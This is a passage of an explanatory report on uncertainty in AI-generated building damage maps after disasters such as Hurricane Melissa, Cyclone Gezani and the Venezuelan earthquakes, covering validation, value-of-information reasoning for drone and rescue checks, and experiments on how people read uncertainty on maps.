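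For the parish of St. Elizabeth, the lab used aerial photographs, and its map had a precision of 91% but a recall of only 76%. The low recall may reflect the sharper images rather than a worse map. In a sharper image, the analyst who labels the validation sample can see a missing strip of roof that would be invisible from a satellite, and each one the network overlooks lowers its recall. This makes validation figures based on different kinds of image hard to compare.

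Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their precision and recall measure agreement with an expert who reads the images, except where they have field data. Measured against the expert, recall ranges from 74% in Rolling Fork to 99% in Lahaina, but it was 43% in the independent check of health facilities after the Turkish earthquakes.

### Repair or error in Toamasina

After Cyclone Gezani, the lab mapped the city of Toamasina in Madagascar twice. The map from 15 February 2026 gave an estimate of 23,000 damaged buildings (55%), and the map from 29 March gave 13,000 (43%). The totals are not comparable because the March images covered less than half the area. When the lab compared buildings visible on both dates, it found that it had labelled many of them damaged in February but undamaged in March.

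Some owners had surely repaired their roofs. But the two maps also made different kinds of errors. In February, recall was 97% and precision 79%. In March, recall was 83% and precision 87%. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 buildings were damaged and nobody repaired anything:

| | February map | March map |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings labelled damaged | 485 | 415 |
| Intact buildings labelled damaged | 129 | 62 |
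| All buildings labelled damaged | 614 | 477 |

The apparent damage falls from 61% to 48% without any repairs. If the errors on one map are independent of those on the other, about 195 buildings change from "damaged" to "undamaged", nearly a third of those marked in February. An agency that mistook these changes for repairs could withdraw help from families who still have no roof.

Robinson and colleagues list repair, cleanup, changed visibility and disagreement between the models as possible explanations. They conclude that separating real change from model disagreement would require precisely aligned images and validated error rates. Visiting fifty of the buildings that changed would also help, by showing how many had new roofs.

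The public record of the February map, Microsoft AI for Good Lab's *Cyclone Gezanine (Toamasina, Madagascar)* (2026), has an issue date of 23 March, five weeks after the image was taken. Partners may have received the map earlier, since Robinson and colleagues state that results generally reach partners within hours to days of the images becoming available.

### Several views of Venezuela

Two earthquakes struck northern Venezuela on 24 June 2026. The lab mapped about 210 square kilometres of the coast around La Guaira from five satellite scenes. It marked 3,000 of about 72,000 buildings as unknown because of cloud. It marked 8,400 as damaged, which is 12% of the buildings it could see. Robinson and colleagues give no precision, recall or interval for this map.

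Where scenes overlapped, the lab recorded any disagreement between them as an attribute of the building, giving some buildings their own measure of uncertainty for reviewers to use later. This works somewhat like an ensemble, but the members should differ more than five networks trained on the same images, because the scenes have different sensors and viewing angles and each has its own model. For example, a wall hidden by the viewing angle in one image may be visible in another.

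Buildings that appear in only one scene get no such uncertainty estimate, and two scenes can produce the same wrong label. For example, if a ground floor has collapsed under an intact roof, every satellite image shows the intact roof. Robinson and colleagues don't report how many buildings appeared in several scenes, or how often a disagreement turned out to be an error.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which organises volunteer mapping, combined the lab's labels with output from its own damage classifier, trained on xBD, and a radar product from two American universities. The team's *2026 Venezuela earthquake* describes how the team compared the sources on a grid of small hexagons and treated agreement as a sign of higher confidence. It calls the labels for single buildings "advisory" and the neighbourhood layers more robust.

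Microsoft's model was trained on the Venezuelan scenes and the volunteers' classifier on past disasters, so their errors should overlap less than those of two networks trained on xBD. The sources can disagree widely. In Caracas, where Microsoft's map had no coverage, the classifier marked 13,827 of 157,252 buildings as damaged, while the radar product detected no damaged buildings. The classifier rated most of the marked buildings as having only minor damage, which radar could easily miss, but it rated 246 as destroyed. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team warns that much of the damage in Caracas is inside buildings or in weak ground floors, and treats its map there as a screening aid for human review.

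Volunteers then looked at the areas that Microsoft's map or the team's own classifier had flagged. In Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas*, the verdict is "accepted" if more than half of the volunteers mark an area as damaged and "uncertain" otherwise, with no verdict for "intact".

| Votes for "damaged" out of ten | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 9 | accepted |
| 6 | accepted |
| 5 | uncertain |
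| 0 | uncertain |

An area where the volunteers split evenly thus gets the same verdict as one where nobody sees damage. The data file also records the share of votes for "damaged", so a careful user can tell the two apart. However, a share of zero may mean either that the volunteers saw intact houses or that they couldn't tell. Volunteers also see only the areas that a classifier has flagged, so they can remove false alarms but can't find damage in areas the classifier missed.

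About 600 volunteers took part over four days. Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* reports that decisions are easy when many people agree and hard when the votes conflict. The team also notes that several people can agree and still be wrong, and it wants field data added before anyone relies on the result.

### Other services and their users

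Other mapping services mostly express confidence in words or for whole areas. The United Nations Satellite Centre, UNOSAT, counted 314 destroyed and 1,183 damaged buildings in the village of Black River the day after Melissa. UNOSAT's *Building Damage Assessment in Black River Village, Saint Elizabeth Parish* (2025) calls the analysis preliminary and not yet validated in the field. The caveat applies equally to all 1,497 buildings, so it doesn't help anyone decide which to visit first.

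Since late 2025, UNOSAT has also used a damage classifier developed with Google Research. After Hurricane Melissa, the classifier gave preliminary damage scores to more than 385,000 buildings. UN Global Pulse, the innovation office that leads the project, reports similarity scores (r²) of 0.84 to 0.94 between the classifier's maps and maps made by analysts. It considers anything above 0.8 fit for operational use.

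The comparison map shows the density of damage. If r² measures how well the densities match, a false alarm and a missed collapse on the same street cancel out. If r² is an ordinary squared correlation, it would equal 1 even for a classifier that found exactly half of the damage everywhere. The score is useful for deciding which district needs the most help, but it does not measure confidence in a single label. In an earlier test of the tool on single buildings, UN Global Pulse reported that reaching an accuracy of 0.75 required a large sample with enough damaged buildings.

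A separate damage estimate for Melissa acts on this difference most fully. PreventionWeb's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE)* reports reasonable confidence in the overall damage but low confidence in individual assets, so it gives results only by parish and type of asset. Because it doesn't label single buildings, readers can't mistake a weak label for a strong one. The results are useful for budgeting reconstruction but not for search and rescue.

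For Venezuela, ACAPS's *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026) advises humanitarian planners to treat the satellite counts as a range of possible estimates, and to be more confident where sources agree. This range is not a 95% interval, because the sources cover different areas and define damage differently. The Free Press Journal's *Satellite assessment indicates widespread damage* reports a radar estimate of 58,870 buildings for the whole affected region, which does not contradict Microsoft's figure of 8,400 for one stretch of coast. The true number could also lie outside the range if all the sources missed the same hidden damage.

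The best-documented use of AI damage maps is estimating debris. UN Global Pulse reports that after Melissa, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used the UNOSAT maps to estimate 4.8 million tonnes of debris, and that the Jamaican prime minister's briefing to parliament referred to the analysis. In Venezuela, UNDP (2026) combined AI damage assessments with building heights and engineering assumptions. Five days after the earthquakes, it published a preliminary estimate of 1.2 million tonnes for La Guaira, without a range. By mid-July, sharper images and field checks had raised the estimate by 75%, to 2.1 million tonnes, according to UNDP's *The Power of Data* (2026). Wrong damage labels may explain some of the increase, but the building heights and engineering assumptions may also have changed.

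UNDP says that being open about the caveats in its estimates won the Venezuelan government's trust, and the government used the estimates in its plans for clearing debris. But neither UNDP nor Direct Relief describes a decision that depended on an interval or on the uncertainty about a single building's damage. In early July, UNDP and the government sent drones to the areas that the rapid assessment had ranked as priorities, so a neighbourhood whose damage the assessment had missed would have been less likely to get a flight.

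## Using uncertainty to decide where to look next

Responders can decide where to fly drones by ranking areas with a rapid assessment, as in Venezuela. They can also use uncertainty estimates to send drones, inspectors or rescue teams where a new observation would change a decision. An expert who reviews an uncertain image re-examines existing evidence, but a new observation requires travel and inspection time, so its value depends on what the team will do with the result.

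### The value of a check

Suppose building A has a 50% chance of having collapsed and building B has a 5% chance. A is more uncertain, with an entropy of 1 bit compared with 0.29 bits for B, but a drone flight to B is more useful. Rescuers will search A whatever the drone shows, but they will skip B unless someone checks it, so a flight there has a 5% chance of finding a collapse that they would otherwise miss.

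value of a check = expected cost of deciding without it − expected cost of deciding with it

For example, let an unnecessary search cost 4 team-hours, and let the rescue organisation count a skipped collapse as a loss of 60.

| | Building A | Building B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision without a check | search | skip |
| Expected cost of that decision | 0.50 × 4 = 2 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 |
| Value of a check if rescuers search A regardless | 0 | 3 |
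| Value of a check if they would call off the search of an intact A | 2 | 3 |

B is the better choice in both cases, unless it takes much longer to reach. The drone would save more per hour at A if a flight to B took twice as long and rescuers would call off the search of A once they learned it was intact.

These figures assume that the check always reveals a collapse. Suppose instead that the drone misses four collapses in ten because the roofs look intact. If its picture showed no collapse at A, there would still be a 29% chance that A had collapsed, so the rescuers would be right to search it anyway. The check at A would then be worthless, and the one at B would be worth 1.8 team-hours.

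Lenjani, Bilionis and colleagues (2019), in *A Resilience-based Method for Prioritizing Post-event Building Inspections*, apply similar reasoning to safety inspections. For each building, they find the safety rating with the lowest expected cost if nobody inspects it. They then choose the inspections that minimize the total expected cost within a budget. The method needs a price for each kind of mistake, including possible casualties, and a community would have to agree on these prices before the disaster.

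Inspecting a building can also be worthwhile because it provides information about others. Sheibani and Ou (2021), in *Adaptive Local Kernels Formulation of Mutual Information*, explain that always inspecting the most uncertain building is wasteful because such buildings tend to be extremes in the data, such as the tallest or the oldest, and reveal little about ordinary houses. Sheibani and Ou instead choose buildings that share the most information with those left uninspected. In a simulation of the 2018 earthquake in Anchorage, Alaska, their method reached acceptable predictions with fewer inspections, each of which can take two person-hours.

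### Spreading reports across Beirut

Selvakumaran, Rolland and colleagues (2025), in *Improving operational use of post-disaster damage assessment for Urban Search and Rescue*, designed two methods for rescue teams in the field. Such a team may have only a laptop without a graphics processor, little electricity and nobody trained in data analysis. The first method, belief propagation, spreads a few damage reports to places that nobody has visited:

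1. Divide the city into squares of 10 by 10 metres.
2. Link squares that have similar satellite data or lie close together.
3. Enter each report from the ground as evidence of high or low damage in its square.
4. Let every square send messages to the squares linked to it, and add up the messages that each one receives.
5. Repeat until the evidence has reached every square, then convert it into probabilities.

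evidence in a square = its own report + sum of messages from linked squares

message = affinity × (sender's own report + messages to the sender from its other links)

The affinity sets how strongly damage in one square suggests damage in a linked one. When a square passes information to a linked square, it leaves out whatever it received from that square, so that the same information doesn't count twice.

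Suppose a report of damage counts as 10 units of evidence, each message between linked squares passes on 40% of the evidence, and every square starts with one unit for "damaged" and one for "intact". A square linked to the report receives 4 units, so 5 of its 6 units are for "damaged" and its damage probability is 83%. A square one link further away receives 1.6 units and has a probability of 72%. A square that no report has reached stays at 50%, which Selvakumaran and colleagues treat as ignorance. When another report arrives, the team adds it and runs the calculation again.

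The researchers tested belief propagation only on the port explosion in Beirut on 4 August 2020. The damage records came from engineers' surveys of the buildings, but the researchers simulated reports arriving over time by revealing a growing share of the records. They also ran a deep network on the same ordinary laptop.

| Buildings already assessed | Accuracy, belief propagation | Accuracy, deep network | Minutes, belief propagation | Minutes, deep network |
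|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 65% | 68% | 20 | 112 |
| 25% | 67% | 70% | 23 | 165 |
| 50% | 72% | 75% | 24 | 186 |

Belief propagation ran five to eight times faster but was about three points less accurate. Its F1 score stayed below 0.6 until 35% of the buildings had been assessed, and it passed 0.8 only at 80%. The survey of Beirut continued until 11 September, so at a steady pace the engineers would have needed about 13 days to reach 35%. The search for survivors is normally over by then. Selvakumaran and colleagues acknowledge that such unreliable labels could waste a team's time and reduce its trust in the model.

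With 5% of buildings assessed, most predictions were too uncertain to use as damage labels. A coordinator could still use them to see which districts lack information. The study doesn't test whether sending teams to those districts would have raised the F1 score sooner than visiting buildings in another order.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

The other method is a graph network, a neural network that uses links between buildings. Each building has statistics from its pixels in satellite images, and buildings with similar statistics are linked. The network learns from buildings that engineers have already assessed and predicts the damage class of the rest.

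This network outputs an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each class, rather than the softmax probabilities of an ordinary classifier. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. This distribution yields two uncertainty scores, vacuity for missing evidence and dissonance for conflicting evidence.

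vacuity = number of classes ÷ sum over classes of (evidence + 1)

Beirut's survey used three classes, which are "safe or minor damage", "restricted use" and "unsafe". Some invented buildings show the difference:

| Evidence for the three classes | Probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33% each | 1.00 | none |
| 20, 20, 20 | 33% each | 0.05 | high |
| 27, 0, 0 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.10 | none |

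Two buildings with equal probabilities have the same entropy, but their vacuity and dissonance can differ. Selvakumaran and colleagues treat vacuity as a measure of epistemic uncertainty and dissonance as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. High vacuity is therefore a reason to inspect a few similar buildings, while high dissonance is a reason to look more closely at the building itself.

Selvakumaran and colleagues tested the graph network on three disasters and compared it with a Bayesian network on two of them.

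| Disaster | Reference labels | Accuracy, graph network | Accuracy, Bayesian network | Minutes, graph and Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beirut explosion, 2020 | Field survey | 75% | 76% | 28 and 123 |
| Haiti earthquake, 2021 | Field survey | 74% | 75.8% | 29 and 144 |
| Turkey–Syria earthquakes, 2023 | Satellite images of Turkish cities | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The field surveys make the Beirut and Haiti results more informative than most tests of damage classifiers. For Haiti, the network also used facts such as each building's age and number of floors. Engineers collected these facts after the earthquake, so the test shows what a city might gain from surveying its buildings in advance. The Turkish labels separate only "no visible damage" from severe damage or collapse.

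The evidence that high uncertainty identifies wrong labels is less clear. In all three disasters, the researchers report an AUROC for vacuity or dissonance that was typically higher than for existing measures, and at worst comparable. However, they describe the curves partly as a measure of how well the model separates damage classes, which is different from how well uncertainty separates wrong labels from right ones. They also contradict themselves about Beirut, describing the network as highly certain in the areas it misclassified in one passage and reporting higher uncertainty there in another. If the network was certain in those areas, a team following the uncertainty map would have gone elsewhere.

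Selvakumaran and colleagues suggest sending drones or people to areas where dissonance has a higher AUROC than vacuity, and revising the damage classes or training labels where vacuity has the higher AUROC. Calculating an AUROC requires the true labels, so a team could follow this advice only after inspecting a fair number of buildings. The advice also applies to a whole area and doesn't identify individual buildings to visit.

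*Multimodal, uncertainty-aware structural damage assessment for post-disaster Urban Search and Rescue* (Selvakumaran, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, describes what rescue teams need from such tools. Teams have few confirmed labels and unreliable connections, the situation keeps changing, and they must justify their priorities as they set them. A useful system therefore has to be fast, make sense to non-specialists and revise its estimates as reports arrive. The abstract adds the 2025 Myanmar–Thailand earthquake to the earlier disasters and claims that sparse ground reports make satellite estimates more timely and reliable, but it gives no figures. Because teams must justify their priorities, they have good reason to work out the value of a check. A coordinator who sends the drone past building A to reach building B will have to explain why, and an uncertainty score alone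 isn't enough to explain that choice.

### Information against distance

Xu, Reisi Gahrooei and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling for Automated Post-Disaster Rapid Damage Assessment*, let the model choose a drone's next stop. They use a Gaussian process, which predicts a damage score for every building from its location and features, with a spread that is usually smaller near buildings the drone has already observed. The drone goes to the building with the highest value of

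−|p − 0.5| + τ × spread − λ × distance²

Here p is the probability that the damage exceeds a chosen level, and distance is measured from the drone's current position. The first term favours buildings that could fall on either side of that level, the second favours places the model knows little about, and the third penalises long flights. The constants τ and λ set the balance. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.5, three invented buildings compare as follows:

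| Building | p | Spread | Distance | Value | Value without the distance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.26 | −0.25 |

The drone flies to D, although C is more uncertain. It observes the damage, the model updates its predictions, and the calculation starts again.

Both tests were simulations. On an artificial map with three damaged areas, the drone mostly followed the edges of the damage, and the model reached about 86% accuracy. The other test simulated a tsunami and used 1,000 buildings in Seaside, Oregon. The damage to ten of them was known at the start. The table shows the results after 100 rounds, with travel in relative units.

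| Choice of next building | Accuracy, new model | Travel, new model | Accuracy, standard Gaussian process | Travel, standard Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and distance | 85% | 44.7 | 77% | 32.9 |
| Information only | 83% | 64.1 | 75% | 46.3 |
| Random | 82% | 77.9 | 81% | 82.5 |

With the new model, the full rule cut travel by 43% and raised accuracy by three points compared with random choice. Random choice was four to six points more accurate than either rule when used with the standard Gaussian process. Using a model's uncertainty to decide where to look next can therefore be worse than choosing at random if the model is a poor fit.

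The saving in travel is plausible beyond this simulation. *Spatial Uncertainty Analytics for Budget-Limited Inspection of Hyperspectral Scenes* (2026) compared ways of choosing 15 sites in a drone survey unrelated to disasters. Sites chosen to be spread out covered 17.5% of the total uncertainty on a route of 0.24 kilometres, while sites at the peaks of uncertainty covered 6.3% on a route of 0.44 kilometres.

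The 0.5 in the rule suits a team that wants an accurate map, but for rescue it would favour building A over building B. With the figures used earlier, a search is worthwhile when the chance of collapse exceeds 4 ÷ 64, or about 6%. Replacing 0.5 with 0.06 in Xu and colleagues' rule would make the first term favour B, whose 5% chance of collapse is just below the threshold for a search.

### Collapsed buildings among intact ones

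Neighbouring buildings can differ sharply, as many did in İslahiye. One may have a weak ground floor while the next, built ten years later, does not. Methods that use reports on one building to estimate damage to its neighbours could therefore miss a collapsed building among intact ones.

A collapsed building that nobody has visited may be linked to six buildings that teams have reported intact. In the belief-propagation example, each report adds 4 units of evidence that the unvisited building is intact. Its estimated damage probability falls from 50% to 1 ÷ 26, or about 4%, below the 6% at which a search becomes worthwhile. With this much evidence, its uncertainty is also low, so neither a rescue team nor a drone would go there.

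Linking buildings with similar satellite data, as Selvakumaran and colleagues do, partly solves this problem. The model would then pass messages between heaps of rubble across the city instead of between a heap of rubble and the intact house next door. But a building that has collapsed under an intact roof looks like the intact houses, so the model would still link it to them. Xu and colleagues name uneven damage as one of their main challenges and give the model features such as the year of construction, the number of storeys and the floor area. These features help if they explain why one building collapsed and its neighbour didn't.

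Braik and Koliou (2026) respond to the objection most directly in *A Two-Stage Bayesian Framework for Multi-Fidelity Sequential Updating of Spatial Fragility Fields*. Their method spreads evidence from a damage classifier across 17,290 buildings hit by the 2011 Joplin tornado. It estimates from the data how much information to share between buildings, and they state that it doesn't assume that nearby buildings, or buildings of the same type, perform identically. It is meant to keep uncertainty high where known features don't explain the differences between buildings. They concede that it may need more flexible assumptions where the hazard changes abruptly or buildings differ in unrecorded ways.

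Their tests don't establish whether spreading evidence between neighbouring buildings hides isolated collapses. In Joplin, it brought predictions for unobserved buildings closer to the classifier's later outputs, but the classifier could have missed the same collapses. In their artificial data, true damage severity varied smoothly across the map, so neighbours rarely differed sharply. Even then, spreading the evidence reduced the mean squared error of the probabilities by only 13% in areas without observations, in a test with noisy evidence and a biased starting estimate.

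To look for collapses that the map missed, a team can reserve some checks for randomly chosen buildings in areas the map shows as intact. If 2% of the buildings in those areas have collapsed, 100 random checks would have an 87% chance of finding at least one, provided the inspectors can recognise a collapse.

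## Reading uncertain maps under time pressure

A coordinator deciding where to send the next team usually reads the uncertainty off a map, often in a hurry. They may read it correctly and still choose badly, or they may avoid every uncertain place, which can look careful without improving their choices. Several experiments distinguish these possibilities, although they used maps of terrain, wildfires, floods and aftershocks instead of building damage.

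### Landing a helicopter in 25 seconds

Korporaal, Ruginski and Fabrikant (2020), in *Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, asked 34 volunteers to imagine flying for the Swiss air rescue service. On each map, they chose one of six landing sites near a person in distress. Slopes of up to 10 degrees were ideal, 10 to 15 degrees acceptable, and anything steeper unsuitable. The site also had to be at least 100 metres from cables and power lines and 200 metres from ski lifts. If several sites met these conditions, participants were told to choose the one closest to the person.

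Everyone saw eight maps with uncertainty marked and eight without. Black dots covered areas where the true slope could differ from the mapped slope by more than 5 degrees, enough to move it into the next class. A dotted site mapped as acceptable might therefore be too steep, while one mapped as ideal would still be usable if it were one class steeper.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, had 25 seconds per map and saw a countdown, while the other half had no time limit. The researchers based the limit on a preliminary study, in which 11 people took 34.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8.8. They subtracted one standard deviation from the average to get 26 seconds and rounded down to 25. They measured accuracy, response time and confidence, tracked eye movements, and gave participants a stress questionnaire before and after the task.

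The analysis covers 488 decisions. It excludes those on the first map, which participants used to get to know the task, and those they did not make in time.

| | Correct site | Chose the farther site with the ideal slope | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, no dots | 90.8% | 30.6% | 26.4 s |
| No limit, dots | 90.4% | 58.5% | 30.6 s |
| 25-second limit, no dots | 89.9% | 30.6% | 16.9 s |
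| 25-second limit, dots | 86.3% | 65.4% | 16.9 s |

Neither the dots nor the time limit had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, but the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. The dots multiplied the odds of a correct answer (correct answers per wrong answer) by an estimated 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 1.46. If accuracy is 90% without the dots, that interval corresponds to about 80% to 93% with them. The interval for the time limit, 0.30 to 2.07, corresponds to about 73% to 95% from the same starting point. The task was also easy, so the dots had little room to improve accuracy.

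The time limit may not have put people under much pressure. Those who had it answered after 17 seconds on average, eight seconds before the limit, although they ran out of time on 28 decisions. The questionnaire showed no significant change in worry, distress or engagement, and Korporaal and colleagues think the participants probably did not feel stressed. They cite an earlier landing-site experiment in which people did best under medium time pressure and worst under high pressure, so a shorter limit might have given a different result.

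Participants without a time limit spent about four seconds longer on maps with dots but were no more accurate. Eye tracking showed that when the map had dots, people looked longer at the map and the slope legend and less at the legends for distance and obstacles. Confidence fell slightly, by about a quarter of a step on the answer scale. If damage maps have a similar effect, an uncertainty layer could draw a coordinator's attention away from a blocked road.

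### Avoidance or good judgement

The dots had a much clearer effect on which of the correct sites people chose. Participants chose the farther site with the ideal slope about 31% of the time without the dots and 62% of the time with them. The odds rose by a factor of 3.9 (95% confidence interval 2.56 to 5.86), and the time limit did not detectably change this effect. An earlier conference abstract, *How are map-based decisions influenced by uncertainty visualization* (Korporaal and Fabrikant, 2019), reported that the dots influenced decision outcomes. The full analysis narrows this finding to the choice between two acceptable sites.

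Korporaal and colleagues attribute the shift to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Participants accepted a longer distance to avoid a possibly bad landing site. But because the researchers scored both sites as correct, the experiment can't show whether the dots led to better choices.

Someone who weighs losses and gains equally might choose the farther site too. The researchers estimate that a slope mapped as acceptable but marked with dots has a one-in-three chance of being too steep. Suppose the closer site saves two minutes if it is usable and adds six minutes if the pilot has to divert. The expected saving is ⅔ × 2 ≈ 1.3 minutes and the expected loss is ⅓ × 6 = 2 minutes, so the farther site is better. If a diversion adds only three minutes, the expected loss falls to one minute and the closer site is better. The participants had no such figures,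 so we can't tell whether they avoided uncertainty too much.

Whether people avoid uncertain places seems to depend on the task. Korporaal and colleagues describe an experiment by Hope and Hunter in which people choosing an airport site favoured areas with low uncertainty, even though the soil there was often poor enough to rule those areas out. In another, by Kübler, people choosing a house more often picked one in an uncertain zone. Korporaal and colleagues suggest that the kind of risk may explain the difference, since a rescue puts lives at stake and a house purchase offers a possible gain.

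### Pale colours and wildfire risk

The way a map shows uncertainty can also change what people do. In wildfire experiments from 2016, 180 people decided whether to stay at a marked place or leave, and earned money for good decisions. With enough time, they did about equally well however the uncertainty was shown. Korporaal and colleagues report that under time pressure, they decided most accurately when the map used different hues, rather than shades of one colour, transparency, simple borders or text.

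People can perform equally well with text and maps but behave differently. In the same wildfire study, participants who were not under time pressure evacuated more often with text than with maps (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024, *Transparent Risks*). When people evacuate more often, more of them escape a fire but more also leave home needlessly, so the overall score can stay the same.

Matzen and colleagues then ran three evacuation experiments. In the first, people were less likely to evacuate when the map used transparency to show risk than when it used other visual displays. The second changed the hue, and evacuation rates were low regardless of colour. The third added clear borders between risk levels, and *Transparent Risks* reports that these reduced the effect but did not remove it.

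Transparency is a natural way to show uncertainty on damage maps, and Hertel and colleagues do something similar by giving buildings stronger colours where the network is more certain. A house labelled "destroyed" with a probability of 55% would then look paler than one with 95%, and a hurried reader might think it was less damaged. In the evacuation experiments, however, transparency showed the level of risk itself, so paler areas were safer. An experiment on aftershock maps tested transparency as a sign of uncertainty.

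### Where will there be more aftershocks?

Schneider, McDowell and colleagues (2022), in *Effective uncertainty visualization for aftershock forecast maps*, tested 884 people from California, Oregon and Washington online. They registered the design and the main analysis before collecting data. Each participant saw a forecast of the number of aftershocks in the week after an invented earthquake, in one of four displays:

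- The forecast alone, without its uncertainty.
- The forecast beside a separate map of its uncertainty.
- One map on which colours became more transparent as uncertainty rose.
- Two maps showing the lower and upper bounds of a 95% interval.

The researchers set the bounds two standard deviations below and above the most likely number. A place with high uncertainty therefore had very different colours on the two maps. Before starting, participants had to answer questions about the instructions, including one on the fact that many more aftershocks than forecast can occur where uncertainty is high.

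Participants first read the forecast and its uncertainty at marked places, then clicked on places that matched a given description. In the main task, they saw two places and predicted which would have more aftershocks in the coming week. When both places had low uncertainty and one had a higher forecast, participants chose the higher forecast at least 92% of the time with every display. The table shows the results when the two forecasts were equal and only the uncertainty differed. Its figures for the three uncertainty displays combine the reported averages and differences.

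| Display | Read the uncertainty of a marked place correctly | Found a place with the requested uncertainty | Chose the more uncertain place | Same, when both forecasts were low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | – | – | 52% | 86% |
| Separate uncertainty map | 95% | 96% | 23% | 27% |
| Transparency | 88% | 87% | 13% | 14% |
| Lower and upper bounds | 83% | 70% | 59% | 88% |

Participants who saw the separate map read the uncertainty best, yet most expected fewer aftershocks at the uncertain place. Those who saw the two bounds read it worst but were the most likely to expect more aftershocks there. If the experiment had tested only map reading, the separate map would have seemed the best choice.

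Schneider and colleagues count the more uncertain place as the correct answer when both forecasts are low. Aftershock numbers are skewed because one aftershock can set off a sequence of its own. Suppose place A has one aftershock every week, while place B has 0, 0, 1, 5 and 5 over five weeks. Both have a median of one, but B averages 2.2, so B is the greater worry for an emergency manager preparing for a bad week.

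The experiment, though, asked where there would be more aftershocks next week. The researchers treated the forecast as a median, so in any one week B is as likely to have fewer aftershocks than A as it is to have more, and choosing A was not clearly a mistake. Someone who understood this would have chosen each place about half the time. Yet 68% of the people with the separate map, and 76% of those with transparency, chose the less uncertain place in at least 11 of 12 comparisons. They were also more confident when they chose it.

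When both forecasts were low, people who saw only the forecast chose the more uncertain place 86% of the time, presumably because of other features of the map. Adding the two bounds raised this by only 1.7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3.3 to 7.2. In these comparisons, the bounds avoided the harm done by the other two displays but did not clearly improve on showing the forecast alone.

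People may have looked only at the upper bound, or taken uncertainty as a sign of a poor forecast. Colour may also explain the results, because people tend to read darker colours as "more", and uncertain places were dark on the map of upper bounds but pale on the other two displays. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so reversing the colours of a separate uncertainty map might be enough to change people's choices.

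A house labelled "no damage" on a damage map is much like a low forecast, because uncertainty about it can only mean more damage. Hertel and colleagues' map of maximum damage works like the map of upper bounds, so it is worth testing against pale colours on people who have to choose which houses to check.

### Slower maps and safer routes

An experiment on emergency deliveries during a flood gave people a harder task. Fifty-eight students planned routes through road networks on 48 maps, which used six different displays of the flood risk. They earned 20 Australian cents for every route that turned out to be open. They had to weigh the risk on each stretch of road against its length:

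chance of getting through = product over all stretches of (1 − risk per unit of length)^length

If each unit of road has a 10% risk of being blocked, a route three units long has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of being open. A detour six units long with a 3% risk per unit has a 0.97⁶, or 83%, chance of being open, so it is safer.

Students planned fastest when shades of red or blue showed the risk, and they liked these maps best. They chose safer routes when striped textures or warning signs showed it, but planning took several seconds longer. Across the six displays, the correlation between typical planning time and average risk was −0.83. But the differences in risk were small. Routes planned with red shading were about two percentage points more likely to be blocked than those planned with sketchy lines, another of the slower displays.

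The researchers suggest that people pay closer attention when a map takes more effort to read. With only six displays, some other feature of the designs could also explain the pattern. The students also had no time limit, so they could spend the extra seconds the safer map required. A dispatcher with calls waiting might not have time to finish reading it.

The number of blocked routes did not differ reliably between displays. Whether a route was blocked depended on chance, so a student could plan well and be blocked, or take a foolish risk and get through. Any test of damage maps has the same problem. If a team skips a house with a 30% chance of collapse and the house turns out to be intact, the decision was still poor under the losses assumed earlier for searches. Researchers therefore need to score the choice by the probabilities as well as the result.

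*Volcanic hazard map visualisation affects cognition and crisis decision-making* describes how 81 people near a volcano in New Zealand read maps of a hypothetical eruption while researchers tracked their eye movements. Compared with maps showing separate hazard areas, maps with continuous zones from low to high hazard could lead people to look at the map less but feel more threatened and make more cautious decisions under pressure. Early-stage maps, which are associated with higher uncertainty, took more mental effort to read.

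### When the uncertain building is the one to search

Avoiding an uncertain place was safe in the landing task because another site was available, but a rescue team that avoids an uncertain building can leave people inside it. The table applies the earlier penalties, 4 team-hours for an unnecessary search and 60 for a skipped collapse, to four invented buildings.

| Label | Chance of collapse | Expected cost of searching | Expected cost of skipping | Choice of a team that avoids uncertainty |
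|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed | 95% | 0.2 | 57 | search |
| Destroyed | 55% | 1.8 | 33 | skip |
| No damage | 40% | 2.4 | 24 | skip |
| No damage | 2% | 3.9 | 1.2 | skip |

The cautious team makes the right choice for the first and last buildings, but it is wrong to rule out the two uncertain ones in the middle. Skipping them has an expected loss of 57 team-hours, compared with about 4 for searching them. If the team has time for only one search, it should still go to the building with a 95% chance of collapse.

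Rescue teams should search buildings that may have collapsed, but other responders should stay away from them. If a clinic has a 40% chance of collapse, a rescue team should go and look, while an ambulance crew should take its patients elsewhere. A grey "uncertain" mark leaves both to work out what it means for their task. A map of the chance of collapse would be easier to use, because the rescue team could search every building above 6% and the ambulance crew could choose the clinic with the lowest figure. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated.

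A sharp boundary between flagged and unflagged buildings could also lead readers to assume that the unflagged ones carry no risk of error. Hurricane forecasts often show a cone that contains the storm's path with a probability of about 66%. Korporaal and colleagues cite several studies in which people saw no risk outside the cone, although the storm can easily pass there. On a damage map, some unflagged buildings will be just below the threshold, and the model will have classified others confidently but wrongly.

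### From volunteers to rescue teams

The participants in the landing, flood-route and aftershock experiments were volunteers, students or online workers who were not recruited for experience in emergency response. Korporaal and colleagues point out that helicopter pilots might have used their experience and done the task differently. A rescue coordinator may know that an uncertain label calls for a closer look, or may distrust the whole map after two wrong labels.

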